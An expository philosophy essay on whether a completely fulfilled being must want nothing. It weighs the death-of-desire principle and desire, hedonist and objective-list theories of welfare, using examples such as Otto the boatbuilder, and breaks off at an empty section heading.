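# Complete Fulfilment, the Absence of Desire, and the Welfare of Beings That Want Nothing

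## What do fulfilment, desire, lack and welfare mean here?

Philosophers of welfare, or well-being, ask what makes a life go well for the one who lives it. Two common answers are getting what one wants and feeling content, and "fulfilment" can mean either. A completely fulfilled being would have nothing left to want. Plato, the Epicureans and Buddhist thinkers all had views about how well such a being fares, and philosophers working on desire, depression and pleasure have now taken up the question again.

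Suppose a boatbuilder called Otto wanted for most of his life to finish a boat of his own design and to see his daughter settled in a trade. Both things happened, and so did the smaller things he hoped for. One morning he wakes up in no pain and wants nothing. He doesn't want breakfast or a second boat, and he has no wish for the day to continue or to end. How well is he doing?

There is a short argument that his condition is no accident. Someone completely fulfilled lacks nothing. To want a thing is to lack it, since nobody seeks what they already have. So someone completely fulfilled wants nothing. If that is right, it is awkward for the view that welfare comes from getting what one wants, because a person who succeeded completely would have no wants left and so no source of welfare. But every step depends on an ambiguous word. "Lack" can mean the absence of a good, an unsatisfied desire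 or a felt sense that something is missing. The other words also need clarifying before the argument can be judged.

### Desire

*Desire* (2009), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses the example of Nora, who wants tea. Typically she will make herself a cup, but she also finds the thought of tea pleasant, keeps thinking about it, and sees having it as a good idea. Theories of desire differ over which of these effects is essential. On the most widely held theory, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. On a rival theory, it is to be disposed to feel pleasure when the thing seems to be the case and displeasure when it seems not to be. Other philosophers identify desire with an appearance of goodness, or with a role in the brain's reward-based learning. On the learning theory, a creature could have desires without being able to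 move or feel.

These theories disagree about what Otto has lost. If desire is a disposition to act, nothing he could learn about how to get things would move him out of bed, though he might still be glad to hear that his daughter is well. If desire is a disposition to feel, he would not be glad either. The action theory also allows him idle wishes that no action can serve, such as the wish never to have been born. Some action theorists reply that such wishes are not true desires.

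Most theorists take the object of a desire to be a state of affairs. Nora's desire for tea is a desire that she drink some, probably soon, so a full cup she never drinks would leave it unsatisfied. On the simplest test, a desire is satisfied if the state of affairs that is its object obtains.

People want some things for their own sake (intrinsic desires) and others only as a means to something else (instrumental desires). In *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, Chris Heathwood describes a woman who wants snow in the mountains only because she has a ski trip planned. She has to cancel the trip, so when the snow falls, it doesn't seem to do her any good. Because of cases like this, most philosophers who tie welfare to desire count only intrinsic desires. Heathwood has doubts about this restriction, because a father who badly wants to see top marks on his son's report card may want them only as a means,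 yet getting them seems good for him. From here on, "desire" means intrinsic desire unless otherwise stated. This makes little difference in Otto's case, because an instrumental desire must serve some end and he has no ends.

A person can also have a desire without thinking about it. Ben may want new skates for two or three months but think about them only now and then. His desire is "standing" for most of that time and "occurrent" when it is active in his mind. Some philosophers hold that only occurrent desires are real, and that what people call standing desires are dispositions to produce occurrent ones. But standing desires seem to explain things. For example, a new tin of tea on a kitchen counter catches Nora's eye because she already wanted to know what tea there was. And if only occurrent desires counted, anyone in a dreamless sleep might qualify as wanting nothing, just as Otto does.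 Otto's case is interesting because he has lost his standing desires too.

Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, distinguishes wanting a thing in the behavioural sense, which is being disposed to try to get it, from being attracted to it. The clearest case of behaviour without attraction comes from Warren Quinn, who imagined a man disposed to turn on any radio he sees turned off, though doing so doesn't appeal to him. A more everyday case is leaving the last slice of pizza to a friend. You say you are full and crave the slice all evening, but you would make the same choice again because you think it is the decent one. You got what you most wanted in the behavioural sense, but not the slice that appealed to you. Heathwood argues that only attraction bears on welfare. So "Otto wants nothing" might mean that he is not disposed to pursue anything, or that nothing appeals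 to him. Either can be true without the other, and the puzzle is hardest if Otto has lost both the disposition and the attraction.

### Thin and thick fulfilment

Heathwood explains that, on standard forms of the view that welfare is desire satisfaction, a desire is fulfilled if and only if the desired state of affairs occurs. The person need not feel anything or even find out. In Derek Parfit's well-known example, you meet a stranger who has what doctors believe is a fatal disease, and you strongly hope for a cure. Years later the stranger recovers, and your desire is satisfied even though you don't know about it. We can call this thin fulfilment. Thick fulfilment also requires that the person feel fulfilled.

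A desire can be thinly fulfilled without the person feeling fulfilled. Suppose that Mara, a medical student, gets the career she wanted and is depressed in it. Some philosophers add a requirement of awareness to the thin notion, so that a satisfied desire benefits a person only if she knows about it. Mara meets that requirement, unlike the person in Parfit's stranger case. Most people in her position probably also want not to be depressed, so they still have a frustrated desire and are not completely fulfilled even thinly. But a person who felt flat and had no wish to feel otherwise would not have that frustrated desire, so she could be completely fulfilled in the thin sense without feeling fulfilled.

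A person can also feel fulfilled without getting what she wanted. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that gives its user whatever experiences she likes, such as the experience of writing a great novel. A user who wanted to write one would feel fulfilled even though she hadn't written it.

All of this carries over to "complete fulfilment". At the least, it means having no frustrated desire, which is true even of a pebble. Richer readings also require having desires that are satisfied, feeling content, or possessing every good there is. If Otto still had his desires on the day his last hope came true, he met more of these conditions that day than on the morning he woke without any desires. The short argument implies that there could be no such earlier day, because a desire would have to vanish the moment it was satisfied.

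### Three families of theory

A person's welfare is what is good *for* that person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* contrasts this with the serenity of a Vermeer, which is a kind of goodness but is not good for the painting. In *Happiness and Well-Being*, Heathwood frames the question of welfare as what directly makes a being better or worse off. "Directly" excludes money and medicine, which help only through what they lead to. We can ask the question about a moment or a whole life, and for Otto the answers may well differ. Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three families.

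Hedonists hold that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, the classical source for this view, held that a pleasure's value grows with its intensity and duration. On this view wants matter only through the pleasures and pains they bring, so if Otto's morning is pleasant, he is doing well. But eating a hamburger and reading Shakespeare do not seem to share any one feeling, so some philosophers define a pleasure as an experience the subject wants to continue. Otto wants nothing, so on that definition he could have no pleasures.

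Desire theorists hold that it is good for people to get what they want and bad for them not to, and more so the stronger the desire. Much of the theory's appeal comes from a thought Peter Railton made famous, that it is hard to believe we benefit someone by giving her things that do not attract her and never would. According to Heathwood, a desire theorist can assess a whole life by adding up all its satisfactions and frustrations, or by asking which life the person most wants to lead. On the first method, Otto has had a good life so far, and this morning adds nothing to it. The second method gives no answer, because he no longer prefers any life to any other.

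Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people for reasons other than pleasure or the satisfaction of desire. Perfectionists add that these things are good because they develop human nature. Otto still knows how to build a boat and his daughter is still fond of him, so on these views his life contains some goods whether or not he cares about them. Some philosophers prefer a hybrid view, on which such goods count only if they please the person or satisfy a desire. Aristotle described happiness as making life "worthy of choice and lacking in nothing". He judged lack by the goods a life should contain, so a man could want nothing and still fall well short of happiness.

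### Levels, benefits and welfare profiles

How well or badly someone is doing is that person's welfare level. A benefit is a rise in level, where the comparison is with how things would otherwise have gone and need not be with the day before: a drug that stops a patient getting worse benefits her even if she never gets better. Luper (2009), in *Well-being and Death*, a review of Ben Bradley's book of that name, gives Bradley's version of the standard formula. If $V_S(w)$ is the sum of what is good and bad in itself for a subject $S$ in a possible world $w$, then

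$$\text{benefit of } E \text{ to } S = V_S(\text{actual world}) - V_S(\text{nearest world without } E),$$

and a negative result is a harm.

Something can benefit a being whose level of welfare is low, and a being can have a high level even though nothing can benefit it. Luper imagines refusing to move to Tahiti and then living through fifteen unpleasant years. Had he moved, the first fourteen would have been pleasant and the last extremely unpleasant. The refusal harms him overall but benefits him during the fifteenth year, even though that year is still unpleasant. Lee (2025), in *Consciousness Makes Things Matter*, imagines a creature called Happy whose only possible experience is a state of pleasure. Happy is very well off, although nobody can do anything for it. Similarly, even if there is nothing you could give Otto, he need not be badly off.

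Mogensen, in *Once More Without Feeling*, gives a common definition of a welfare subject as, roughly, a being whose life can go better or worse for it. This definition excludes Happy, whose welfare cannot change. Lee defines a welfare subject as something that has a welfare level, and argues that Happy must be one because anyone calculating the world's average welfare would have to include it. It is therefore safer to define a welfare subject as a being for which things can go well or badly, and to leave open whether its welfare can change.

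Having a welfare level of zero is different from having no welfare level. Lee compares this to electric charge. A photon has zero charge, whereas the number three has no charge value, and giving it one would be a category mistake. The difference affects averages. Bramble (2014), in *Whole-Life Welfarism*, describes Rip, who had an excellent childhood and an excellent adulthood with a very long period of unconsciousness in between. Suppose Rip had forty good years, at ten points each, and sixty unconscious ones. His average is 4 if the unconscious years count as zeros and 10 if they have no level. Bramble thinks the higher figure is plainly right. He compares a radio turned all the way down, which leaves silence rather than a sound with a volume of zero, and concludes that nobody ever has a level of zero. That seems too strong. Another of Lee's creatures, Balanced, has only an experience that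 mixes pleasure and pain in exactly offsetting amounts, so it does have a level to measure, and that level is zero.

Philosophers disagree about which beings have zero welfare and which have no welfare level at all. Bradley discusses Greg, who has ordinary capacities but never attains anything good or bad, and Marsha, who has lacked the capacity to attain either since birth. He puts both at zero. Luper argues that only Greg has a level, because a being has one only while it has the capacity for goods or evils. On this view, Rip still has a level while he is unconscious, provided he could wake up, because a reversible coma blocks the capacity without removing it. Luper and Bramble therefore disagree about Rip, although both distinguish zero welfare from having no level.

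A single number therefore leaves out a good deal. A being's *welfare profile* covers whether it is a welfare subject, what its level is, what makes up that level, and whether it can gain or lose. Greg and Balanced are both at zero, but nothing good or bad makes up Greg's level, and it could change tomorrow. Balanced has a pleasure and a pain that cancel out and always will. If Otto were in a quietly good mood, a hedonist could easily say that he is a welfare subject, that pleasure puts him somewhat above zero, and that he could still gain or lose. A desire theorist would have difficulty saying whether Otto is a welfare subject.

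## Does complete fulfilment by definition exclude lack?

The short argument about Otto has two premises and a conclusion.

1. A completely fulfilled being lacks nothing.
2. To desire something is to lack it.
3. So a completely fulfilled being desires nothing.

The argument is valid if "lack" means the same in both premises. Suppose a completely fulfilled being desired tea. By premise 2 it would lack tea, but by premise 1 it lacks nothing, so it cannot desire tea or anything else. Someone who doubts the conclusion has to reject a premise or show that the premises use "lack" in different senses.

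### Nothing more to desire

Premise 1 has a long history. Aristotle described a happy life as "lacking nothing" in Book 1 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where he was explaining what makes a good self-sufficient. Because human beings are social by nature, he thought the good must suffice for a person together with family, friends and fellow citizens, not just for someone living alone. He also refused to count happiness as one good among others, because if it were, adding even the smallest good to it would make it more desirable.

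Gasser-Wingate argues in *Aristotle on Self-Sufficiency, External Goods, and Contemplation* that a happy life need not contain every good there is, though that last remark might suggest it. Aristotle plainly did not require a happy person to have every possible pleasure or every sort of honour, so "lacking nothing" has to mean lacking nothing of significance.

In the sixth century, Boethius described happiness in *Consolation of Philosophy* as a good that, once obtained, "leaves nothing more to be desired". He thought it had to contain everything good, because a person could still wish for any good it left out. In the thirteenth century, Aquinas argued in *Summa Theologiae* that the perfect good must completely satisfy a person's appetite, since it would not be the ultimate end if something remained to be desired. He concluded that only God could be this good, because the human will is directed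 at goodness as such and every created thing has only a share of it.

Boethius and Aquinas wrote that happiness leaves nothing *more* to desire, or nothing *remaining*. This is compatible with still having desires, so it is not the conclusion of the short argument, though it may seem to be. A shopper who has found everything on her list has nothing more to look for, even though the list still has twenty things on it. Similarly, if Otto still wanted, on the day of the launch, to have a boat of his own design and a daughter with a trade, then he had two desires while having nothing more to desire.

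### Three senses of lack

"Lack" can mean going without a good, having a frustrated desire, or feeling that something is missing. *De beata vita*, an early dialogue by Augustine, clearly expresses the first sense. It defines being in want as simply not having, in the way that a dark place does not have light and a naked man does not have clothes. The good that matters most in the dialogue is wisdom, so every fool is in want, even if he does not notice.

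These often go together, but not always. A hungry man has no food, has a frustrated desire to eat and feels the lack of a meal. Ines lives on an island where nobody has ever made music. She would have loved it, but she has never heard of it and is contented. If music is good for people, Ines is missing a good, though she has no frustrated desire for it and feels no gap. She also wants her brother, who is at sea, to be alive. He drowned this morning, but the news has not reached her, so she has a frustrated desire and still feels that nothing is missing.

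Her neighbour is in the opposite position. She is miserable because she thinks she has lost a ring that is in her coat pocket. Her desire to have the ring is satisfied, whatever she feels about it, though her desire to know where it is remains unsatisfied. A man who wants revenge on a harmless rival and never gets it has a frustrated desire, and he probably feels it keenly. But unless getting what one wants is itself a good, it is hard to say what good he is missing.

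### Running the argument three times

**Absence of a good.** On this reading, premise 1 means that a completely fulfilled being has every good. That is true by definition if we define complete fulfilment as Boethius defined happiness. Premise 2 means that anyone who desires something lacks a good. This needs its own argument and could be false, since people may desire things that are not good for them, as the man who wants revenge does, or goods they already have.

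Augustine, in *On the Trinity*, agreed with Cicero that it is worse to want what one ought not to want than to fail to get what one wants. He held that someone who gets away with every crime he longs to commit is more wretched for his success. To be blessed, then, a person must have all that he wills and also will nothing ill. Aquinas thought the second condition unnecessary if we understand the first one properly. "Has all he desires" adequately defines the happy man if it refers to what human nature desires, because only the perfect good satisfies that, but not if it refers to whatever a person happens to judge desirable, since getting some of those things keeps him from what his nature desires.

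Both versions are meant to rule out counting a person as happy for having got the wrong things. Neither shows that people cannot desire goods they already have, and Augustine's definition seems to assume that they can. His blessed person *has* all that he *wills*, with both verbs in the present tense. If nobody could will what he had, a person could meet the definition only by willing nothing, which is clearly not what Augustine meant.

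**Frustrated desire.** Premise 1 now follows from even the thinnest definition of complete fulfilment, which is having no frustrated desire. Premise 2 becomes the claim that to desire something is to have a frustrated desire for it. In other words, no desire is satisfied while it lasts. It is easy to miss how strong this is, because there is a trivial claim close by. Write $D(p)$ for "the being desires that $p$" and $L(p)$ for "the being lacks $p$", in the sense of having a frustrated desire for it. The trivial claim is

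$$(D(p) \land \neg p) \rightarrow L(p).$$

If you want something and don't have it, you lack it. Together with premise 1, this gives only the result that a completely fulfilled being has no frustrated desires, which is where we started. To reach the conclusion that it has no desires at all, the argument needs

$$D(p) \rightarrow \neg p.$$

This rules out satisfied desires altogether. It is easy to move from one claim to the other in English because "want" can mean either desire or lack, the latter as in "for want of a nail".

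**Felt want.** Premise 1 holds on this reading only if complete fulfilment includes feeling fulfilled. Premise 2 becomes the claim that every desire brings a sense that something is missing. Standing desires are an obvious problem for this claim, since Ines wants her brother to be alive even when she is asleep. Someone could restrict premise 2 to cravings, which do have to be felt. The conclusion would then be that a contented being has no cravings, which is believable but still allows it many other desires.

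So the argument is either trivial or needs a further premise, depending on the reading. It can also use "lack" in two senses. Someone might begin with a person who has every good, point out that an unsatisfied desire is a kind of lack, and infer that she has no unsatisfied desires. The inference fails unless everything she desires is a good, since she might have every good and still want revenge.

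The reverse inference, from having no unsatisfied desires to having every good, holds only if people desire every good they are missing. Boethius's reasoning doesn't establish this, because he pointed out only that someone *could* wish for a missing good. Ines could wish for music, but she doesn't. Aquinas had a stronger view of what people want. As Wang (2007) explains in *Aquinas on Human Happiness and the Natural Desire for God*, he thought that human beings naturally want to know the causes of things, and that no amount of knowledge in this life ends their questions. Possessions don't satisfy people either, because having them shows their owners how little they suffice. On this view Ines cannot be completely satisfied on her island, however contented she feels. But this is a claim about human nature that the word "fulfilled" does not imply, and it might not be true of a being with smaller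 appetites.

### Why a stone would count as completely fulfilled

The thinnest definition has a further problem. It counts a being $x$ as completely fulfilled if every desire $x$ has is satisfied:

$$\forall p\,(D_x(p) \rightarrow p).$$

A statement of this form is false only if there is a counterexample, which here would be a desire of $x$'s whose object does not obtain. A stone has no desires, so there is no counterexample, and the statement is what logicians call vacuously true of the stone. In the same way, it is vacuously true that every child in an empty classroom is asleep.

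Because the stone has no desires, it is also true that all its desires are frustrated, $\forall p\,(D_x(p) \rightarrow \neg p)$, just as it is true that every child in an empty classroom is awake. The stone is therefore both completely fulfilled and completely frustrated. In Plato's *Gorgias*, Callicles mentions stones to embarrass people who think that those who need nothing are happy. The logical point is more limited and leaves open whether wanting nothing is a good state. It shows only that we cannot infer from the satisfaction of all its desires that the stone is well off, unless we are also willing to infer from their frustration that it is badly off.

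The older definitions mostly avoid the problem, because they require more than the absence of unmet desires. Cohoe, in *What Does the Happy Life Require?*, finds two conditions in Augustine. The Complete Satisfaction Condition is that blessedness requires, and consists in, having all that one wills. If this means only that nothing one wills is missing, a stone meets it, because a stone wills nothing. The Security Condition is that the blessed possess and enjoy the highest good and cannot lose it unwillingly. A stone cannot lose anything unwillingly either, but it fails this condition because it doesn't enjoy anything.

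Aquinas's account also excludes stones, and even animals, from happiness. He defines happiness as the attainment of the perfect good, which requires an intellect that can grasp that good and a will that can desire it. Stenberg (2016), in *Aquinas on Happiness*, reads him as holding that happiness consists in engaging in genuinely good activities and enjoying them, and that perfect happiness is knowing and enjoying God. If that is right, having one's desires at rest is only part of being happy.

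The thin definition needs an extra clause to exclude the stone, and the obvious one is that the being has at least one desire:

$$\exists p\,D_x(p) \;\land\; \forall p\,(D_x(p) \rightarrow p).$$

This also excludes Otto on his desireless morning, and it changes what follows from premise 2. Suppose nobody can desire what is already the case. Under the extra clause, a completely fulfilled being must have some desire. The object of that desire must obtain, because the being is fulfilled, and must not obtain, because the being desires it. That is a contradiction, so no being could be completely fulfilled. Anyone who accepts both premise 2 and the extra clause should therefore conclude that nobody is ever completely fulfilled, rather than that the fulfilled want nothing.

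Another possible clause would require that the being once had desires and that everything it desired has come about. Otto meets this condition and the stone does not, even though neither wants anything now. The clause also excludes a man who lost all his desires in an accident before any of them came true. This fits the way we ordinarily speak of a person's hopes being fulfilled. But the clause would need an exception for desires that people give up. Otherwise, someone who wanted to drive trains at the age of six and lost interest before ever doing so could not be completely fulfilled.

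If complete fulfilment requires having a desire, one simple desire is enough. Imagine a mite that wants only to be warm, and is warm. It is completely fulfilled, while a woman with ninety-nine satisfied desires and one frustrated one is not. The simplest desire theory, as Heathwood words it, ties welfare to the extent to which desires are satisfied, and "extent" could mean a proportion or a balance. If someone has $s$ satisfied desires and $f$ frustrated ones, all equally strong, the proportion is $s/(s+f)$ and the balance is $s-f$. By proportion, the mite scores 1 and the woman 0.99, and the stone has no score because $0/0$ is undefined. By balance, the mite scores 1, the woman 98 and the stone 0. The word "complete" suggests a proportion, but the balance seems a much better guide to how the woman and the mite are doing. So complete fulfilment need not mean a high level of welfare, even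 for a being that has desires.

Ancient writers knew that one way to lack nothing is to need very little. Gasser-Wingate points out that a life could meet Aristotle's condition in this way, or by having many needs and a good supply of everything. Aristotle thought that a flourishing human life takes a good deal, including friends, health, money, tolerable looks and decent children, although contemplation might seem to favour a life of few needs, since a philosopher can do it alone.

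Augustine changed his mind about a related piece of advice. The Roman playwright Terence had written that if what you want cannot happen, you should want what can. Cohoe shows that the young Augustine quoted this line with approval, because nothing happens against the will of a wise man who wants only what is in his power. In *On the Trinity*, an older Augustine called it advice for making a miserable man less miserable. The man who follows it bears his troubles willingly, but he would still prevent them if he could. This objection holds for someone who has only learned endurance, since he still has frustrated desires, but it doesn't apply to someone who has really lost those desires. He satisfies the thin definition, and if he loses every other desire too, he satisfies it as a stone does, by having no desires at all.

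### What happens to a satisfied desire

The definition of complete fulfilment does exclude frustrated desires. It does not exclude desires. To get from the first result to the second, we have to add that a desire never outlasts its own satisfaction:

$$p \rightarrow \neg D(p).$$

This is the contrapositive of the strong claim $D(p) \rightarrow \neg p$, so it repeats premise 2, in the sense of frustrated desire. Put this way, it is a claim about what happens in the mind of someone who gets what she wants, and we cannot settle it by defining "fulfilled".

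Aquinas and Augustine both thought that something remains after desire is fulfilled. *Of God and His Creatures*, an English version of Aquinas's *Summa contra Gentiles*, describes a craving that seeks its object while the object is missing, then rests in it and clings to it once it is present. Augustine wrote that in the life to come, whatever people love will be present and they will not long for anything absent. On his account, love continues after longing stops. Whether we should call this remaining love a desire depends partly on what a desire is. On one of the theories described earlier, a person who clings to what she has still desires it because she is disposed to be pleased by it, even if she has nothing left to do to bring it about.

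Perhaps people stop wanting a thing once they believe they have it, but a desire can be satisfied without their knowing. The stranger in Parfit's example may recover while you go on hoping for years that he will. If all your other desires were also satisfied without your finding out, you would be completely fulfilled in the thin sense and still want everything you had wanted before.

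## Can you still want what you already have?

The idea that desire ends when it gets its object goes back at least to Plato's *Symposium*. After the poet Agathon praises Love as beautiful and good, Socrates asks him whether Love has the things it desires. Agathon says probably not, and Socrates replies that it necessarily doesn't, because whatever desires something lacks it. Love desires beautiful things, so Love must lack beauty, which contradicts Agathon's speech.

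Translators differ over the premise. In W. R. M. Lamb's version, in *Plato in Twelve Volumes, Vol. 3* (1925), Socrates adds that a thing has no desire if it has no lack, which only restates that desire requires lack. In Benjamin Jowett's version, he says that whoever desires nothing "is in want of nothing". That is the converse, and it would mean that Ines, who has never heard of music and so doesn't want it, does not lack it either. Lamb's wording is closer to the Greek and is enough for the argument about Otto.

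Socrates then considers the objection that healthy people say they want to be healthy. He answers that they have their present health whether they want it or not, so it makes no sense for them to desire it. What they want is to be healthy in the future as well, and they don't have that yet.

The reason he gives seems to prove too much. If the present is too settled for anyone to want what they now have, then nobody can want what they now lack either. But a man with toothache wants very much not to be in pain at this moment, even though he can't change the fact that he is.

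The answer also weakens the case for a being that wants nothing. On Socrates's account, someone who had every good thing would still want to keep it all. To remove that desire, we would also have to assume that the person has no doubt about the future or doesn't care about it.

### The death-of-desire principle

Lauria (2017), in *The ‘Guise of the Ought-to-Be’*, gives a more careful version, which he calls the death of desire principle. A desire for something ceases to exist once the person represents that thing as being the case, typically by coming to believe it. If $B(p)$ means that the person believes that $p$, then

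$$B(p) \rightarrow \neg D(p).$$

Unlike Plato's version, this one concerns what a person thinks she has. That is an improvement, because you can still hope that Parfit's stranger will recover when he already has, if you haven't heard. But it means the principle shows at most that people who *know* they are completely fulfilled want nothing.

Lauria's main example is a trip to Niagara Falls. Sam wants to see the Falls, and Mary takes him. While they are both looking at the Falls, Sam says, "I want to see Niagara Falls." Mary is baffled, as anyone would be. Sam could sensibly say that he wants to keep looking, but that is a different desire.

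Lauria also points out that intentions work the same way, since it is odd to intend to do something you believe you have already done. He notes that versions of the principle appear in Plato, Aquinas, Descartes, Locke, Hobbes and Sartre. This history should not count for much, because a dogma would be expected to have a long history too, and Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *The Nature of Desire*, list the principle among the dogmas about desire that philosophers often take for granted.

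The Niagara case is better evidence, but there is another explanation of Mary's surprise. People usually mention a want to get something done about it, so Sam's remark suggests that he can't see the Falls. The remark would be misleading even if he still wanted to see them. In other settings the present tense sounds fine, as when a woman says that she has exactly the job she wants.

### Preferring, keeping and avoiding

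Graham Oddie uses remarks like hers in a chapter of the same collection. He imagines that Hillary Clinton wins the 2016 American presidential election. Her desire to *become* the first female president is over, because nobody can do that twice. But she could happily say that she is now what she most wants to be.

Oddie distinguishes a thin sense of "desire" from several thicker ones. In the thin sense, to desire something is just to prefer that it be the case rather than not. Such a desire is prospective if you are unsure whether the thing is or will be so, satisfied if you are convinced that it is, and frustrated if you are convinced that it isn't. His character Héloise starts out agnostic and hopes that God exists. Then Anselm's argument for God's existence convinces her, and she is deeply satisfied. Later an argument from the existence of evil persuades her that there is no God, and she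 feels frustrated. Her beliefs change twice, but she prefers a universe with God in it throughout.

So prospective desire does die when Héloise becomes convinced, and Oddie can agree with Lauria about that much. The preference survives. A small calculation makes the difference clearer. Suppose Sam values seeing the Falls at $u(S)$ and missing them at $u(\neg S)$, and gives probability $P$ to seeing them. The news that he will see them is worth the amount by which it would raise his expectations:

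$$u(S) - \big[P\,u(S) + (1-P)\,u(\neg S)\big] = (1-P)\,\big[u(S) - u(\neg S)\big].$$

If the two outcomes are worth 10 and 0 to Sam and he thinks the chances are even, the news is worth 5. Once he is at the Falls and $P$ is 1, the news is worth nothing. The second bracket, which measures his preference, stays at 10. So Sam has stopped wanting to see the Falls if "wanting" means hoping for the news, but not if it means preferring to see them.

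On Oddie's account, prospective desires also end when a person becomes certain that she will *not* get what she wanted. Someone who knows that all her hopes have failed has as few prospective desires as someone who knows that all her hopes have come true, so lacking them is hardly a sign of fulfilment.

Aversions raise a further difficulty for the principle. Massin (2017) argues in *Desires, Values and Norms* that positive and negative desires can be defined in terms of each other through negation, so being averse to something is desiring that it not be the case. A father might be averse to his daughter being ill and believe that she is well. By the principle, he no longer desires that she not be ill, so he is no longer averse to her being ill. That is hard to believe, because people don't lose their aversion to illness, prison or fire during the long stretches when they know they are safe.

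A defender could borrow Socrates's answer and say that the father is averse to her falling ill in the future. That is often right, but suppose Paul once nearly posted a cruel letter, and knows that he burned it instead. Nothing about the letter can change now, but he still strongly prefers not to have sent it. The defender will say that Paul feels relief, not aversion. The two sides then agree about Paul's state of mind and disagree only about whether to call it a desire.

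Lauria concedes that the principle has apparent counterexamples. His desire to treat other people with respect seems compatible with believing that he does, and he thinks the same is true of any desire about a general or undated state of affairs. In his doctoral thesis, *The Logic of the Liver*, he defends the principle against such cases, but in his later chapter he leaves readers free to accept a weaker version. If general desires are exceptions, they are important because many of the things people care about most, such as being a good parent, are not tied to a particular time.

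### What theories of desire imply

It would help if a theory of desire could settle the matter. On one theory, to desire something is to be disposed to bring it about. This seems to support the principle, because nobody tries to bring about what they think is already so. Lauria asks how Desdemona could be disposed to marry Othello if she knew she had already married him.

But he doesn't think the explanation works. He imagines that Othello has just had a gin and tonic and believes he can travel back in time. Othello might still be disposed to have that very drink, though he no longer desires it. Similarly, a woman sitting in a warm room is disposed to light the stove if the room gets cold. She has this disposition even while she is warm, just as sugar is soluble even while it is dry. If desires are dispositions, it isn't obvious that her desire has ended.

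On evaluative theories, to desire something is for it to seem good to you, or for you to judge that it is good. Things don't stop seeming good when people get them. Lauria points out that you can't even be happy that Mary is on your side unless you believe she is. He takes this as evidence against evaluative theories, since they don't explain the death of desire, the principle that you stop desiring something once you believe you have it. Oddie, who holds that desires are appearances of value, could instead take it as evidence against that principle.

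On Lauria's own deontic theory, to desire something is to represent it as what *ought to be*. He supports the theory by comparing desires to requirements. It sounds odd to say that Sam ought to answer a question now and that he has answered it now, because the requirement seems to lapse once Sam has met it. If requirements do lapse in this way, the theory explains why desires would too. But many requirements don't lapse when they are met. People ought to respect one another even where they already do, and Lauria accepts that things are sometimes exactly as they should be. His theory therefore commits him only to saying that desires last as long as the matching norms would, and it leaves open which desires end once they are satisfied.

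The desire-as-belief thesis does conflict with the death-of-desire principle. It holds that to desire something is to believe something about its value. *Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference* (1995) states a version in which you desire a thing exactly as strongly as you believe that it would be good. In *Nonbelief and the desire-as-belief thesis* (2008), Charles Cross proved that the thesis and the principle cannot both be true, provided that someone can start with a desire and then simply add the belief that what they desire is already the case.

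1. Clara desires that $p$ and does not yet believe it.
2. By the desire-as-belief thesis, she believes a certain proposition about the value of $p$. Call it $v$.
3. She learns that $p$. This adds to her beliefs and removes none, so she still believes $v$.
4. By the desire-as-belief thesis, she still desires that $p$.
5. By the death-of-desire principle, she does not.

Cross took this as a new reason to deny that desires are beliefs, but someone more confident that they are could equally use it to reject the principle. It may also be possible to keep both the desire-as-belief thesis and the principle. David Lewis had earlier refuted a version of the thesis on other grounds, and Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, pointed out that results like his leave a loophole, since what counts as good may depend partly on the agent's own state of mind. If it does, the proposition Clara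 would have to believe in order to desire $p$ after learning it might no longer be $v$, and step 4 would fail. Lauria doesn't need the loophole, because on his view "ought" belongs to the way a desire represents its object, so a desire is not a belief about what ought to be.

### Satisfied, ended and cancelled

Part of the principle's appeal may come from the word "satisfied". Shaw (2019), in *Desire and Satisfaction*, distinguishes three meanings. It can mean that the thing desired, taken as a proposition, is true, that someone's state of desiring has a true content, as a belief can, or that the desire has come to its normal end. A hungry man's desire to eat ends normally when he eats and his body registers that he has had enough. If a pill erases his hunger instead, the desire ends without being satisfied. Wittgenstein mocked the idea that whatever ends a desire is what the desire was for.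 On that view, someone who wanted an apple but lost his appetite after a punch in the stomach would have wanted the punch.

A desire can continue even when its content is true. Shaw's example is an insatiable desire to eat, which continues while the person is eating. So the claim that a satisfied desire is over is trivially true if satisfaction means that the desire has ended in the normal way, but very doubtful if it means that the desire's content is true. Desire theories of welfare generally use the second sense, as does the definition of complete fulfilment as having no frustrated desire. Someone who confuses the two senses will think that a completely fulfilled being must want nothing.

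One could also define complete fulfilment by normal termination, so that a person is completely fulfilled when all her desires have run their course. Otto might then qualify, and he would want nothing by definition. But this definition suits hunger and thirst much better than love. Otto wanted his daughter to do well in her trade, and it is hard to say what it would mean for him to have had enough of that.

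Some desires seem to end without being either satisfied or frustrated. In *Desires* (2008), Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley discuss someone, whom Shaw calls Tom, who wants to eat and then loses the desire. If Tom eats anyway to avoid offending his host, it seems wrong to say that his earlier desire has been satisfied. If he goes to bed without eating, it seems just as wrong to say that it has been frustrated. McDaniel and Bradley conclude that the desire was *cancelled*. On their theory, every desire has both an object and a condition, and if the condition fails, the desire no longer applies. *Desires with Presuppositions* (2008), a blog post about the article, gives the example of wanting an ice cream later if you still feel like it. The article compares such desires to conditional bets, which you neither win nor lose if the condition isn't met.

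A desire can easily seem cancelled when it is actually frustrated or outweighed. The blog post suggests that if you want tea on condition that there is sugar, you probably just want tea with sugar, so an empty sugar bowl frustrates your desire. McDaniel and Bradley also suggested that wanting Bob to be happy is conditional on his happiness not requiring a billion deaths. The post replies that you would still want Bob to be happy but would more strongly want the billion people to live, and Bradley agreed in a comment on the post.

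Shaw thinks Tom's case doesn't call for a third category. Tom does eat at his host's table, but eating didn't bring his desire to its normal end, because the desire had already ended. The apparent contradiction goes away once we separate these two senses of "satisfied". This seems right about Tom, but it doesn't show that no desire is ever cancelled, and Shaw doesn't claim that it does.

Cancellation and the death-of-desire principle are hard to combine. Suppose you want an ice cream on condition that you still want it when you get it. According to the principle, you stop wanting it as soon as you realise you have it. The condition then fails, and the desire is cancelled just when it should have been satisfied. To avoid this, we would have to say that the condition requires only that you want the ice cream until you get it.

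### When does a satisfied desire benefit anyone?

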